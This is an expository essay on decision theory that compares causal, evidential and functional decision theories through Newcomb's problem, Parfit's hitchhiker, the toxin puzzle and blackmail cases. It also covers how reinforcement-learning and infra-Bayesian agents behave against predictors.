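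Gauthier assumed that people are translucent: others can judge more accurately than chance, but not perfectly, what kind of player they are. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one. In every other meeting, both players defect. With equal numbers of each kind and Newcomb's payoffs, constrained maximizers earn more on average when p is more than about 1.002 times q. With Schwarz's payoffs of $15, $10, $5 and $0, p must be more than three times q.

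Constrained maximization can therefore benefit people even if no two of them ever meet twice. A causal decision theorist can agree, because becoming a constrained maximizer causes other people to treat you better. Gauthier went further and argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to perform the acts that express it. On his view, it is rational for a constrained maximizer to cooperate even when she could defect at the last moment and keep the gains.

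An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) counts against this step. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so his threats no longer work on you. Taking the drug is rational even though it makes you act irrationally. Cooperation is less crazy than what you do on the drug, since a cooperator can explain how her policy benefits her. But Parfit's example shows that a rational disposition can produce irrational acts, so Gauthier needs a separate argument that cooperation is rational.

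### Drinking the toxin

Edward McClennen defended a similar idea about plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). McClennen's sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and rejects any plan she expects to abandon. To carry out such a plan, she has to spend resources on binding herself in advance, as Ulysses was bound with ropes to sail past the Sirens. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, so she saves those resources. McClennen argued that her earlier and later selves both do better this way than by working against each other. A resolute buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case would decide on Monday to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, and would keep the 20 cents.

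Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) makes it harder to believe that resolve is enough. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. The money will reach your account in the morning, and you keep it whether or not you drink.

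By the afternoon, drinking would bring only a day of pain. Kavka thought that a rational person who sees this in advance can't intend to drink, however much she wants the million, because she knows she will have no reason to do it. A resolute chooser replies that she does have a reason, because intending to drink and then drinking gets her a million dollars and a day's illness, while doing neither gets her nothing. She would prefer to intend to drink and then not do it, but she can't plan that, because planning not to drink means not intending to drink.

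If the billionaire came back every week and stopped making offers to people who hadn't drunk the toxin, anyone would have an ordinary causal reason to drink it. That reason is absent in Kavka's version, just as it is in the single Newcomb's problem.

Spohn (2012) argued in "Reversing 30 Years of Discussion" that a causal decision theorist can justify both one-boxing and drinking the toxin. An ordinary model of a decision treats your act as uncaused. Spohn's "reflexive" models add the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce the act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to these too, so your state of mind is a cause of both your act and the contents of the box, much as in Sjölander's causal diagram. Spohn's argument is least convincing when the predictor scanned you long ago, because the state of mind you reach today by thinking about the boxes can't have caused the scan's result.

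### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, avoid this difficulty by not requiring a causal link between choice and forecast. They treat your way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in a situation and returns an act. A good predictor works out what the function will return. Two calculators adding 6,288 and 1,048 will both give 7,336, though neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call such results *subjunctively dependent* on the same function.

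Under FDT, you compare what would happen if your decision function returned one-boxing with what would happen if it returned two-boxing. Changing the output changes both your act and any accurate forecast of it. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

EDT gives the same figures as FDT, but the two theories differ when a correlation doesn't come from the decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Abstaining would be good news about your health, so standard EDT recommends it. FDT and CDT recommend smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend on what your decision function returns.

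Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would bind herself to one-box before the prediction is made, but in the smoking lesion problem she would refuse to bind herself to abstain from smoking, because abstaining wouldn't protect her from cancer. FDT recommends what she would have chosen in advance, even if she never made a commitment.

### Three ways to pay the driver

FDT gives a different answer from both of its rivals in another of Parfit's examples. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you will give her $1,000 once you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether you will. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

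Once you are in the city, paying can't cause your rescue and gives you no new evidence about it, so both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money. The driver probably foresees that you would keep it and leaves you behind. On average, people who would refuse to pay lose $990,000, while people who would pay lose $10,990. Paying is the better policy if the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 percent.

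The traveller could end up paying for any of three reasons:

| | Why she pays in the city | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Binding promise | Breaking it would cost her more than $1,000 | A way to bind herself while still in the desert |
| Reputation | Refusing would harm her chances later | Future dealings, and someone who hears what she did |
| Policy | Paying is part of the best policy | A driver who can tell how she decides |

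A binding promise changes what she stands to lose in the city. If she follows CDT, the promise is worth up to $979,010 to her in the desert. Her reputation gives her a causal reason to pay if refusing would reduce her chance of another such rescue by more than 0.1 percentage points, but she has no such reason on her last journey.

A policy gives her no further payoff in the city. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares it to a reputation that takes effect immediately. If the driver can partly see how the traveller decides, a plan to refuse makes him trust her less in this very encounter. Topper calls FDT's advantage "costless commitment", because the agent acts as she would have bound herself to act, without paying for a device or needing an opportunity to use one. (She still pays the driver, of course.)

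Gratitude and promise-keeping probably make some people more willing to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. To set these motives aside, *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) suggests replacing the driver with an unpleasant, unconscious machine that demands you burn the money and destroys itself before you reach the cash machine. Carlsmith would still want to be someone who pays. He asks why, if he would gladly strap a bomb to his arm in the desert to make himself pay later, he shouldn't just pay without the bomb.

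Carlsmith suspects that much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "rational". Everyone agrees that it is better to be a person who pays, and that you should commit to paying if you can. I think this view slightly understates the disagreement, because the two sides give different advice to a traveller who is at the cash machine and has made no commitment.

### What binding on Monday can repair

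An agent that follows CDT can fix part of the problem by binding itself, but this depends on when each predictor scans it. Suppose one predictor scans the agent on Sunday and fills its box or leaves it empty before Monday. On Monday, the agent can bind itself for free to one-box with either predictor, both or neither. A second predictor scans it on Tuesday. Both offer their boxes on Wednesday, and each predicts the agent's choice with 99 percent accuracy.

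Binding itself to one-box with the Tuesday predictor raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. Binding itself to one-box with the Sunday predictor can't affect what is in that box and would cost the agent $1,000. CDT therefore recommends binding only for the Tuesday predictor. FDT recommends one-boxing with both, whether or not the agent can bind itself on Monday.

| Agent | Sunday predictor | Tuesday predictor | Expected total |
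|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unable to bind itself | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT, binds itself on Monday | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The causal agent would end up richer with a cruder device that could bind it only for both predictors or for neither. CDT recommends binding for both, since the $979,000 gain outweighs the $1,000 loss. The Sunday predictor will probably have foreseen this and filled its box, so the agent can expect $1,980,000, as much as an FDT agent. But if the agent could choose between the two devices on Monday, it would pick the more precise one to save $1,000, and its expected total would be $979,000 lower.

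Soares accepts that causal reasoners mostly do well in repeated games, but argues that they can't make commitments that reach back to before they decided to commit. How much this costs them depends on when the scans happen. Over 100 weekly rounds with a new scan before each, an agent that can first bind itself just after the first scan does badly only in round one, and can expect $98,021,000 against $99,000,000 for FDT. If a single scan, made before the agent could bind itself, determines the contents of all 100 boxes, the agent can expect only $1,100,000.

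Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct decision theory should imply that agents ought to use it. They object that CDT implies an agent should stop following it in future predictor problems but keep following it in those already under way. A two-boxer can reply that the two cases differ because, on Monday, she can still influence Tuesday's scan but not Sunday's.

### Policies in a simulated population

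Topper tested FDT in a simulated population whose members play single games and keep no record of one another. After each generation, the program copies 1 percent of the agents, with higher earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1 percent, with lower earners more likely to be removed. It also gives 0.1 percent a new type at random.

In Topper's Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. At the start, a third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as CDT recommends, and a third follow FDT. Each player sees a signal of the other's type that is right 90 percent of the time. FDT agents cooperate only when the signal identifies the other player as an FDT agent, because the other's choice is likely to depend on the same function only in that case. In the first generation,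 FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1.

FDT agents came to dominate even when defectors outnumbered them about nine to one at the start, although this took longer and required random changes of type. When the signal was at most 60 percent accurate, FDT agents saw no benefit in cooperating and did no better than defectors. At around 65 percent accuracy, they eventually took over.

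Topper also simulated a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, which has the same structure as the hitchhiker's problem. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the small prize behind after seeing both boxes full. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT took over even when every agent began with CDT. When Topper chose the prizes and the accuracy at random, FDT quickly took over in three of six runs. The two theories can tie in such runs because FDT, like CDT, recommends two-boxing when the predictor is too inaccurate, given the sizes of the prizes, for one-boxing to do better on average.

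In a third game, players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess as they do, and in the first round they guess 21.05, which is exactly right, while CDT agents guess 23.68. This result is weaker evidence about CDT, because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, a treatment he admits is rather shallow.

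The simulations support the claim that a policy can be beneficial without records or repeated meetings. But two-boxers already accept that the disposition to one-box can spread, and selection depends on what agents do, whatever their reasons. So Gauthier's constrained maximizers, or agents with a fixed rule to cooperate on a certain signal, would spread just as well. The Prisoner's Dilemma model also has no impostors that send the FDT signal and then defect. An impostor would average 9.4 against an FDT agent, while two FDT agents average 6.7 against each other, so impostors would do very well until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal.

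### When a good policy requires a bad act

Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT sometimes recommends acts that plainly harm the person who performs them. Suppose a blackmailer knows something that would ruin you and wants $1 to keep quiet. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to face blackmail again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because a person who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz replies that you *have* received it, and that not being blackmailed is no longer one of your options.

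The policy calculation is less one-sided than this suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and the blackmailer threatens only people he expects to pay, a policy of refusing is better only if he errs less than about once in a million predictions. If he is 99 percent accurate, refusing costs an average of $10,000 and paying costs about $1. Schwarz's objection still applies in full if the blackmailer is accurate enough.

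The philosopher Will MacAskill takes the objection further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He describes two open boxes, one of which you must take. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there because she expected you to go right. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected you to go left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

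FDT recommends the left-hand box, even though you can see the bomb in it and know that taking it will kill you. As a policy, going left has a one in a trillion trillion chance of a terrible death, while going right almost certainly costs $100. Going left is therefore the better policy unless you value avoiding that death at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

MacAskill appeals to Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that if you know for certain what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. The principle is attractive, but as Carlsmith points out, it also rules out paying the driver. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay therefore can't use it to reject FDT's advice about the bomb. Defenders of FDT can add that almost nobody who adopts the policy of going left ever sees a bomb, so it is misleading to judge the policy by its one unlucky victim. That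 is a good defence of adopting the policy, but it doesn't give the victim much reason to take the box.

Gauthier's later paper "Assure and Threaten" (1994) proposes a test that treats the two cases differently. Roughly, you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying in the desert, but the person facing the bomb fails it, because burning to death is worse than paying $100.

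Gauthier's test seems the most appealing form of the policy view, but it gives up some of the benefits of commitment. Carlsmith describes aliens who will invade unless they predict that you would respond by destroying the world. Under Gauthier's test, you wouldn't destroy the world after an invasion, because doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made the threat. The aliens can foresee this, so they invade.

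Another response accepts the critics' use of the word "rational". The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats FDT's recommendations as following from a general commitment, made in advance, to act in whatever way it would have been good to bind oneself to. It suggests that decision theory could study which choices are rational, while a separate theory studies how to make our future selves act irrationally. This makes it easier to understand how somebody might take the left-hand box, but it no longer gives someone who never made the commitment a reason to do so.

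Schwarz suggests that people who follow CDT can get many of the same benefits if they have suitable preferences. If you would rather suffer ruin than give in to a blackmailer, CDT recommends refusing to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave you alone. CDT also recommends that a traveller pay the driver if she cares enough about treating the driver fairly. Such people would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that situations like it practically never arise in our world.

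He also describes a person who is deciding whether to have children. The person knows that having them would make his life miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to not existing. FDT therefore recommends having children. The example shows that FDT does not only recommend what you would have committed yourself to earlier, because nobody could have committed himself to anything before his father decided to have him.

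### Predictors that don't copy the decision

FDT doesn't recommend one-boxing against every accurate predictor. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, or might rely on your past choices. Neither method requires anything like running your decision function. On the most natural reading, FDT then treats the correlation like the one between smoking and the lesion, and recommends taking both boxes in a single round.

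The same goes for Neal's predictor, which uses facts such as height and education. In repeated play against a record-based predictor, FDT and CDT would both recommend one-boxing when it improves later forecasts enough. FDT's advice therefore differs from CDT's mainly when the predictor simulates you or reads your disposition by examining how you reason.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that one-boxing must be correct once we assume that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure. But MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The calculator is running a different algorithm if the minus sign means what it does here, but the same algorithm in a different notation if the sign marks positive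 numbers. He argues that whether a predictor has run *your* algorithm may likewise depend on how someone chooses to interpret its outputs.

Following FDT can also require you to suppose something mathematically impossible. If your function returns two-boxing, supposing that it returns one-boxing is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. Schwarz worries that anything would follow from such a supposition, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but they note that mathematicians think about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible.

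Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most people can avoid the problem. They can suppose that their decision algorithm, whichever one it is, returns one-boxing. This is possible because they might have had a different algorithm, and the supposition still leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The problem remains for an agent that is certain which algorithm it uses, as an artificial agent with access to its own code might be. Kocurek prefers CDT and offers this repair without accepting functional decision theory.

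### The moment from which to judge a policy

The best policy depends on what you know when you choose it, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a clear way to decide which past state of knowledge counts. In one of his examples, a predictor commits to a scheme before finding out whether a certain digit of pi is odd or even. She will give you $1,000,000 if the digit is even and she predicts that you would have paid her $1,000 had it been odd. If the digit is odd, she will ask you for the $1,000. It turns out to be odd, so she asks you to pay.

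A policy of paying is worth $499,500 to someone who thinks odd and even equally likely and trusts the predictor completely, but minus $1,000 to someone who already knows the digit. If you learned the digit at school, years before you heard of the scheme, then you never knew about the scheme without also knowing the digit. The policy view therefore has to rely on a state of knowledge that you were never in.

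Choosing a policy from an even earlier point of view doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith asks whether you should return to your childhood, when you may have belonged to a religion you now reject, or to some imagined state before you knew anything. An adult who knows better has little reason to follow a policy that looked best to a badly informed child. But if you may use everything you have learned since, you will know that the digit is odd and that there is a bomb in the left-hand box, and you will no longer have that reason to pay or go left.

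You could commit today, using everything you know now. The essay on commitment argues that people lose almost nothing by starting this late, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for their earlier dispositions to matter. That is probably true of most people, but not of the agent that the first predictor scanned on Sunday. A causal reasoner's best policy on Saturday would have been to take one of that predictor's boxes, but by Monday it is to take both.

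## The view that agents who learn need repeated problems

Each view so far assumes that the chooser already knows that the predictor exists, how often it is right and what it does with its forecasts. FDT also assumes that she knows which forecasts depend on her own decision function. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks this leaves out a large part of the problem. Realistic agents have to learn these facts, and learning normally takes a series of trials.

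Kosoy's complaint applies to CDT, EDT and FDT. Each is a rule for choosing, given a finished model of the world. For EDT the model is a set of probabilities, for CDT a network of physical causes, and for FDT a network that also includes logical connections. She argues that a kind of model means little without a method for learning models of that kind. If an agent could not learn from any experience which logical connections hold, advice that relies on those connections is useless to it.

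Kosoy therefore studies the repeated problem with agents that use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards, and comes to favour the acts that have brought more. She claims that nearly any reasonable program of this kind will end up one-boxing, even though it looks like a causal decision theorist in treating its acts as its own to set and trying to learn what follows from them. The program has no separate access to physical causes, so when it finds that the million turns up when it takes one box, its model treats one-boxing as what makes the money appear.

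The claim has some experimental support. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic, unmodified learning programs came to maximise expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also concludes that what such programs learn depends crucially on how the rewards are designed. In Newcomb's problem the rewards depend on the predictor, so the claim needs to be tested with different predictors.

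### What an averaging learner finds

One kind of learner keeps an average of the rewards from each act. It usually takes the act with the higher average but occasionally tries the other at random, which programmers call exploration.

Suppose the predictor foresees the learner's actual acts, including exploratory ones, with 99 percent accuracy. One-boxing then averages $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, the same figures that FDT gives for the single choice. The learner will notice this gap quickly, and Kosoy's claim is correct in this case.

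Now suppose the predictor knows only the probabilities with which the learner will act, and can't foresee which act will be drawn. Let x be the learner's probability of one-boxing, and let the predictor fill the box with probability x. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever act is drawn. One-boxing earns xR on average, and two-boxing earns xR + r.

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average over all rounds |
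|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 | $990,010 |
| 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $10,990 |

Two-boxing looks $1,000 better at every value of x, so a learner that updates its averages and gradually shifts towards the act that looks better will two-box more and more. Each shift of one percentage point costs it $9,990 a round, but it can't detect this loss by comparing the two acts, because both averages fall together.

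Exploration works like a small randomised experiment, the usual way scientists tell causes from correlations. If the predictor foresees even the random draws, the learner's evidence that one-boxing brings the money is of the same sort as a drug trial's evidence that a drug works. If the predictor knows only the probabilities, the experiment shows no effect of the choice on the box's contents, and the learner ends up agreeing with CDT. A two-boxer can fairly point out that this learner one-boxes only where the experimental evidence would make anyone doubt that the box's contents are settled before the choice.

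### Predictors that watch and predictors that read code

Kosoy accepts a limit of this kind herself. In an online discussion with Abram Demski, who also works on decision theory for learning agents, she expects an agent to two-box against a predictor that only analyses the agent's code. She expects it to one-box if the predictor learns from its past choices, because the agent can then discover that one-boxing several times in a row gets the box filled.

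A simple learner could fail even against a record-based predictor. If the predictor copies the last choice, one-boxing in one round fills the box in the next. A program that credits each act only with the reward from the same round can easily miss this connection. It has to remember its last act and give some weight to the next reward. It can then learn to follow the rule in later rounds.

Kosoy's distinction is also a little too coarse for predictors that read code. As she points out elsewhere in the discussion, a predictor can be perfect only if the agent doesn't randomise or the predictor has access to the random numbers the agent will use. A predictor that runs the agent's code with those same numbers will foresee the exploratory acts, and one-boxing will have the higher average payoff. So the learner's behaviour depends on whether the predictor uses the random numbers, which a predictor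 that reads code may or may not do.

### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a general result about problems in which rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. A policy can be probabilistic, such as one-boxing 90 percent of the time. They think a predictor that knows the policy is the more realistic case for AI, because a program can act more or less at random, but anyone with its code can estimate the probabilities.

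The result concerns *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if every act it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. In symbols, write q(a | π) for the expected reward of act a when the agent's policy is π. Then π is ratifiable if it gives positive probability only to acts for which q(a | π) is as high as for any other act. (In problems with several situations, this must hold in each of them, and q includes later rewards.)

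Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate a value for each act and, in the long run, take only the acts with the highest estimates. They also assume that the estimates become accurate if the policy converges. They prove that such a learner's policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. This is because if the final policy included an act that was worse than some alternative, the alternative would eventually have the higher estimate, and the learner would move away from the policy.

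When the predictor knows only the probabilities of the agent's choices, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem. An agent that is certain to one-box always finds a full box, but two-boxing would then pay $1,001,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable even though it is the best policy. If the predictor instead foresees each act, one-boxing is ratifiable and the theorem does not rule out learning it.

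At least one ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach one. Bell and colleagues give the example of Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death waits in the city where he predicts you will be. If Death chooses each city with the same probability as you do, choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always gives nearly all its probability to one city can't settle on this policy. Death will usually be waiting in the city the learner favours, so the learner's estimate of that city's reward falls until it switches to the other city, where the same thing happens. Bell and colleagues also describe a problem with three acts in which even a learner that can mix its acts evenly is pushed away from the only ratifiable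 policy.

Failing to settle can be profitable, however. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is the learner's favoured act, and the learner takes its favoured act 99 percent of the time. The learner favours the act with the higher average reward over all past rounds. If it starts by favouring one-boxing, it gets $1,000,000 a round until it happens to try both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Two-boxing becomes the favourite, so the next opaque box is empty and the learner almost certainly gets $1,000. This cuts the average for two-boxing to $501,000, and the learner returns to one-boxing. Two-boxing then needs about 1,000 successful trials before its average is higher again, which takes roughly 100,000 rounds.

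This learner one-boxes almost all the time, though it never converges to one-boxing. Bell and colleagues also prove conditions on how often a learner whose exploration dies away can take each act in the long run, and those conditions don't rule out this pattern. So a weaker form of Kosoy's claim can hold even against a predictor that the theorem covers. But the outcome depends on which act the learner happens to favour at the start. If it starts by favouring two boxes, it finds that one-boxing averages nothing and two-boxing averages $1,000, so it never has a reason to change.

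A more reliable remedy is to learn the value of whole policies. An agent could one-box with 90 percent probability one month and 10 percent the next, then compare its total winnings. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work usually found that such learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward among those they consider. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about environments that can simulate the agent. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments, because the rewards depend on what it would do.

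### Where the averages mislead

Even a predictor that foresees every act can teach a simple learner the wrong lesson. In a problem known as XOR blackmail, your house has a 1 percent chance each year of a termite infestation that would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether you have termites may write to you and ask for $1,000. He writes only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you would pay on receiving his letter. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".)

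When the learner gets a letter and pays, the year always turns out to be free of termites, and when it gets a letter and refuses, there are always termites. After a letter, it therefore loses an average of $1,000 when it pays and $1,000,000 when it refuses, so it starts to pay. Yet paying has no effect on the termites. A steady payer loses an average of $10,000 a year to termites and another $990 to the letter writer, while a steady refuser loses only the $10,000. Following the averages leaves the learner worse off here, although the same habit makes a learner rich in Newcomb's problem.

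Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn in a different way. Kosoy described it in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid had it landed heads. A policy of paying is worth ($1,000,000 − $100)/2 = $499,950 a round, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. (Carlsmith's wager on a digit of pi replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic.)

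No round includes both a payment and a prize. The learner has a choice only when the coin lands heads, and then it sees that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. A learner that credits each choice with the reward from the same round will therefore stop paying, however many rounds it plays. Kosoy doubted that an agent could learn from observation alone that its prizes depend on what it would have done if the coin had landed heads.

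If the agent can bind itself before each toss, it can learn the value of doing so by comparing the rounds in which it did, which average $499,950, with the rounds in which it didn't, which average nothing. Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy replied that the commitments would have to expire after some finite time. That limits the damage but leaves open how long a commitment should last, and Demski hoped for a method without an arbitrary cutoff.

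### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An agent that faces a good predictor is in this position, because it can't contain a complete model of something that is modelling it. Kosoy therefore sees predictor problems as one case of a more general difficulty in learning.

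An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, so it can specify one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis about an infinite string of digits might require every second digit to be zero and allow the others to be anything. The agent starts with a weight for each hypothesis. It finds a policy's worst expected reward under each hypothesis, and picks the policy with the highest weighted average of these worst cases.

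This solves XOR blackmail. One hypothesis is that termites come with a 1 percent chance whatever the agent does, and it leaves open when letters arrive. Under this hypothesis, refusing every letter guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000 a year. A rival hypothesis, that termites never come when the agent pays, also fits everything the agent has seen. But the rival guarantees very little, because the letter may not arrive, and then termites might come. According to Kosoy, an agent that gives some weight to the first hypothesis will learn to do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees, so it has to refuse.

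For Newcomb's problem, the agent also needs a hypothesis in which the predictor may forecast anything, but the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever proves a forecast wrong. This hypothesis is bizarre, but no observation contradicts it if the predictor never makes a mistake. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore false forecasts. The worst case is then a correct forecast, which yields $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. *Belief functions and decision theory*, which develops the mathematics, calls this the Nirvana trick. Kosoy and Appel later found a less artificial version, in which the hypothesis treats a false forecast as impossible.

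In counterfactual mugging, the agent also has to remember what was at stake before the coin landed. If it saw heads and forgot about tails, it would refuse to pay. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping the value of the branch that didn't happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that each possibility contributes a value of the form λE + b, where E is the expected reward from now on, λ is a weight, and b is the value already settled in the other branch.

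After heads, λ is 1/2 (before a final rescaling that doesn't affect the choice). If the predictor forecast that the agent would pay, b is $500,000, so paying is worth 1/2 × (−$100) + $500,000 = $499,950. If he forecast a refusal, b is $0, so refusing is worth $0. The other two combinations involve a false forecast, so they are never the worst case. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

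### Forecasts that nothing tests

Kosoy says that in a repeated problem of this kind, an infra-Bayesian agent converges to the payoff of the policy that was best in advance, which is what supporters of FDT want. For this to hold, the agent must give some weight to the right hypothesis from the start, and the problem must satisfy a condition called *pseudocausality*. Roughly, this means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has zero probability. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* works through repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, and states a theorem that relies on pseudocausality.

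Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition because the coin lands heads half the time, which tests the forecast. The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Topper simulated, can violate it. If the predictor expects you to take both boxes on seeing them full, it leaves the large one empty, so you never see both full and can't prove it wrong. An agent that plans for the worst case can't rule out this forecast, so a policy of leaving the $1,000 guarantees the agent nothing.

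The traveller in Parfit's desert has the same problem if the driver predicts perfectly. A driver who expects the traveller not to pay leaves her behind, so she never reaches the city to show that she would have paid. But if the driver sometimes stops for people at random, even for one in a thousand, the traveller's policy will occasionally be tested. The condition then holds, and the theory recommends paying.

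Kosoy pointed out that agents could add the randomness themselves by sometimes acting differently than they intended. Another repair gives infinitely small probabilities to situations that never arise. She called both repairs "a little hacky". She was also open to keeping pseudocausality as a test of which problems are fair, since one can always invent an environment that punishes a particular kind of agent. This might be reasonable, but it would be awkward to accept for anyone who adopted the policy view because of the hitchhiker.

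Aryal and colleagues wrote what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning program. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 1 and 10, and it took one box when the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate. This is the best policy, and it matches the usual threshold of 1/2 + r/(2R). However, they gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they note, it had nothing to learn. The experiment shows that a program can carry out the decision rule, but it doesn't test Kosoy's claim that an agent could discover the right behaviour by playing.

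Their other experiments show that planning for the worst case can reduce an agent's reward. In one, the more rewarding of two options carried a small risk of catastrophe in some of the simulated worlds. When only 1 percent of worlds contained this trap and an ordinary Bayesian agent knew this, that agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 percent of worlds contained the trap but the Bayesian agent thought only 1 percent did, its shortfall was about 610 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 9.6. Aryal and colleagues also say that their bounds on the shortfall grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Such bounds don't guarantee that the agent's average loss per round will shrink as it gains experience.

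### An agent with no time to learn

A guarantee about long-run results matters little to an agent that hardly cares about the future. Demski raised this point with Kosoy, describing a predictor that learns from the agent's choices but encounters the agent so rarely that, after discounting, the extra $1,000 now outweighs all the later gains from one-boxing. The agent two-boxes every time, although it would rather be an agent that predictably one-boxes.

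Kosoy answered that this agent *should* two-box, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. If it can also make a commitment that the predictor will notice, it will take both boxes now and commit itself for the next round. Her own results concern agents whose δ is close to 1. An agent that starts out ignorant needs to be patient, or it will not have time to learn.

Demski thought that impatience was the wrong explanation. If the predictor and the agent can study each other's code and think for a while before the first round, the predictor is likely to be right from the start. An agent that predictably one-boxes then gets more money in that first round, which an impatient agent should want as much as a patient one. The same applies to the last predictor problem an agent expects to face.

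Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right in the first round. The agent might have met many similar predictors before, but then it could already have learned to one-box from those trials. Demski suggested that the agent could practise on smaller problems in its head, an idea related to his notion of logical time.

Kosoy's question is a good one, but it has a simpler answer, which is that people can learn from trials they take no part in. Someone who has watched the Being play against a thousand strangers has strong evidence that it is accurate, even if she will face the boxes only once. Her evidence comes from a long series of trials, as Kosoy says it must, but the need to learn doesn't make every predictor problem a repeated one for the person choosing.

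### Whether learning can justify a choice

If a learner ends up one-boxing, a two-boxer can accept this as a fact about the program and deny that it bears on what anyone has reason to do. Learners also settle on acts that nobody should want to copy, such as paying the letter writer in XOR blackmail. An averaging learner would also lose Arntzenius's baseball bets, because it would come to bet on the Red Sox after either announcement.

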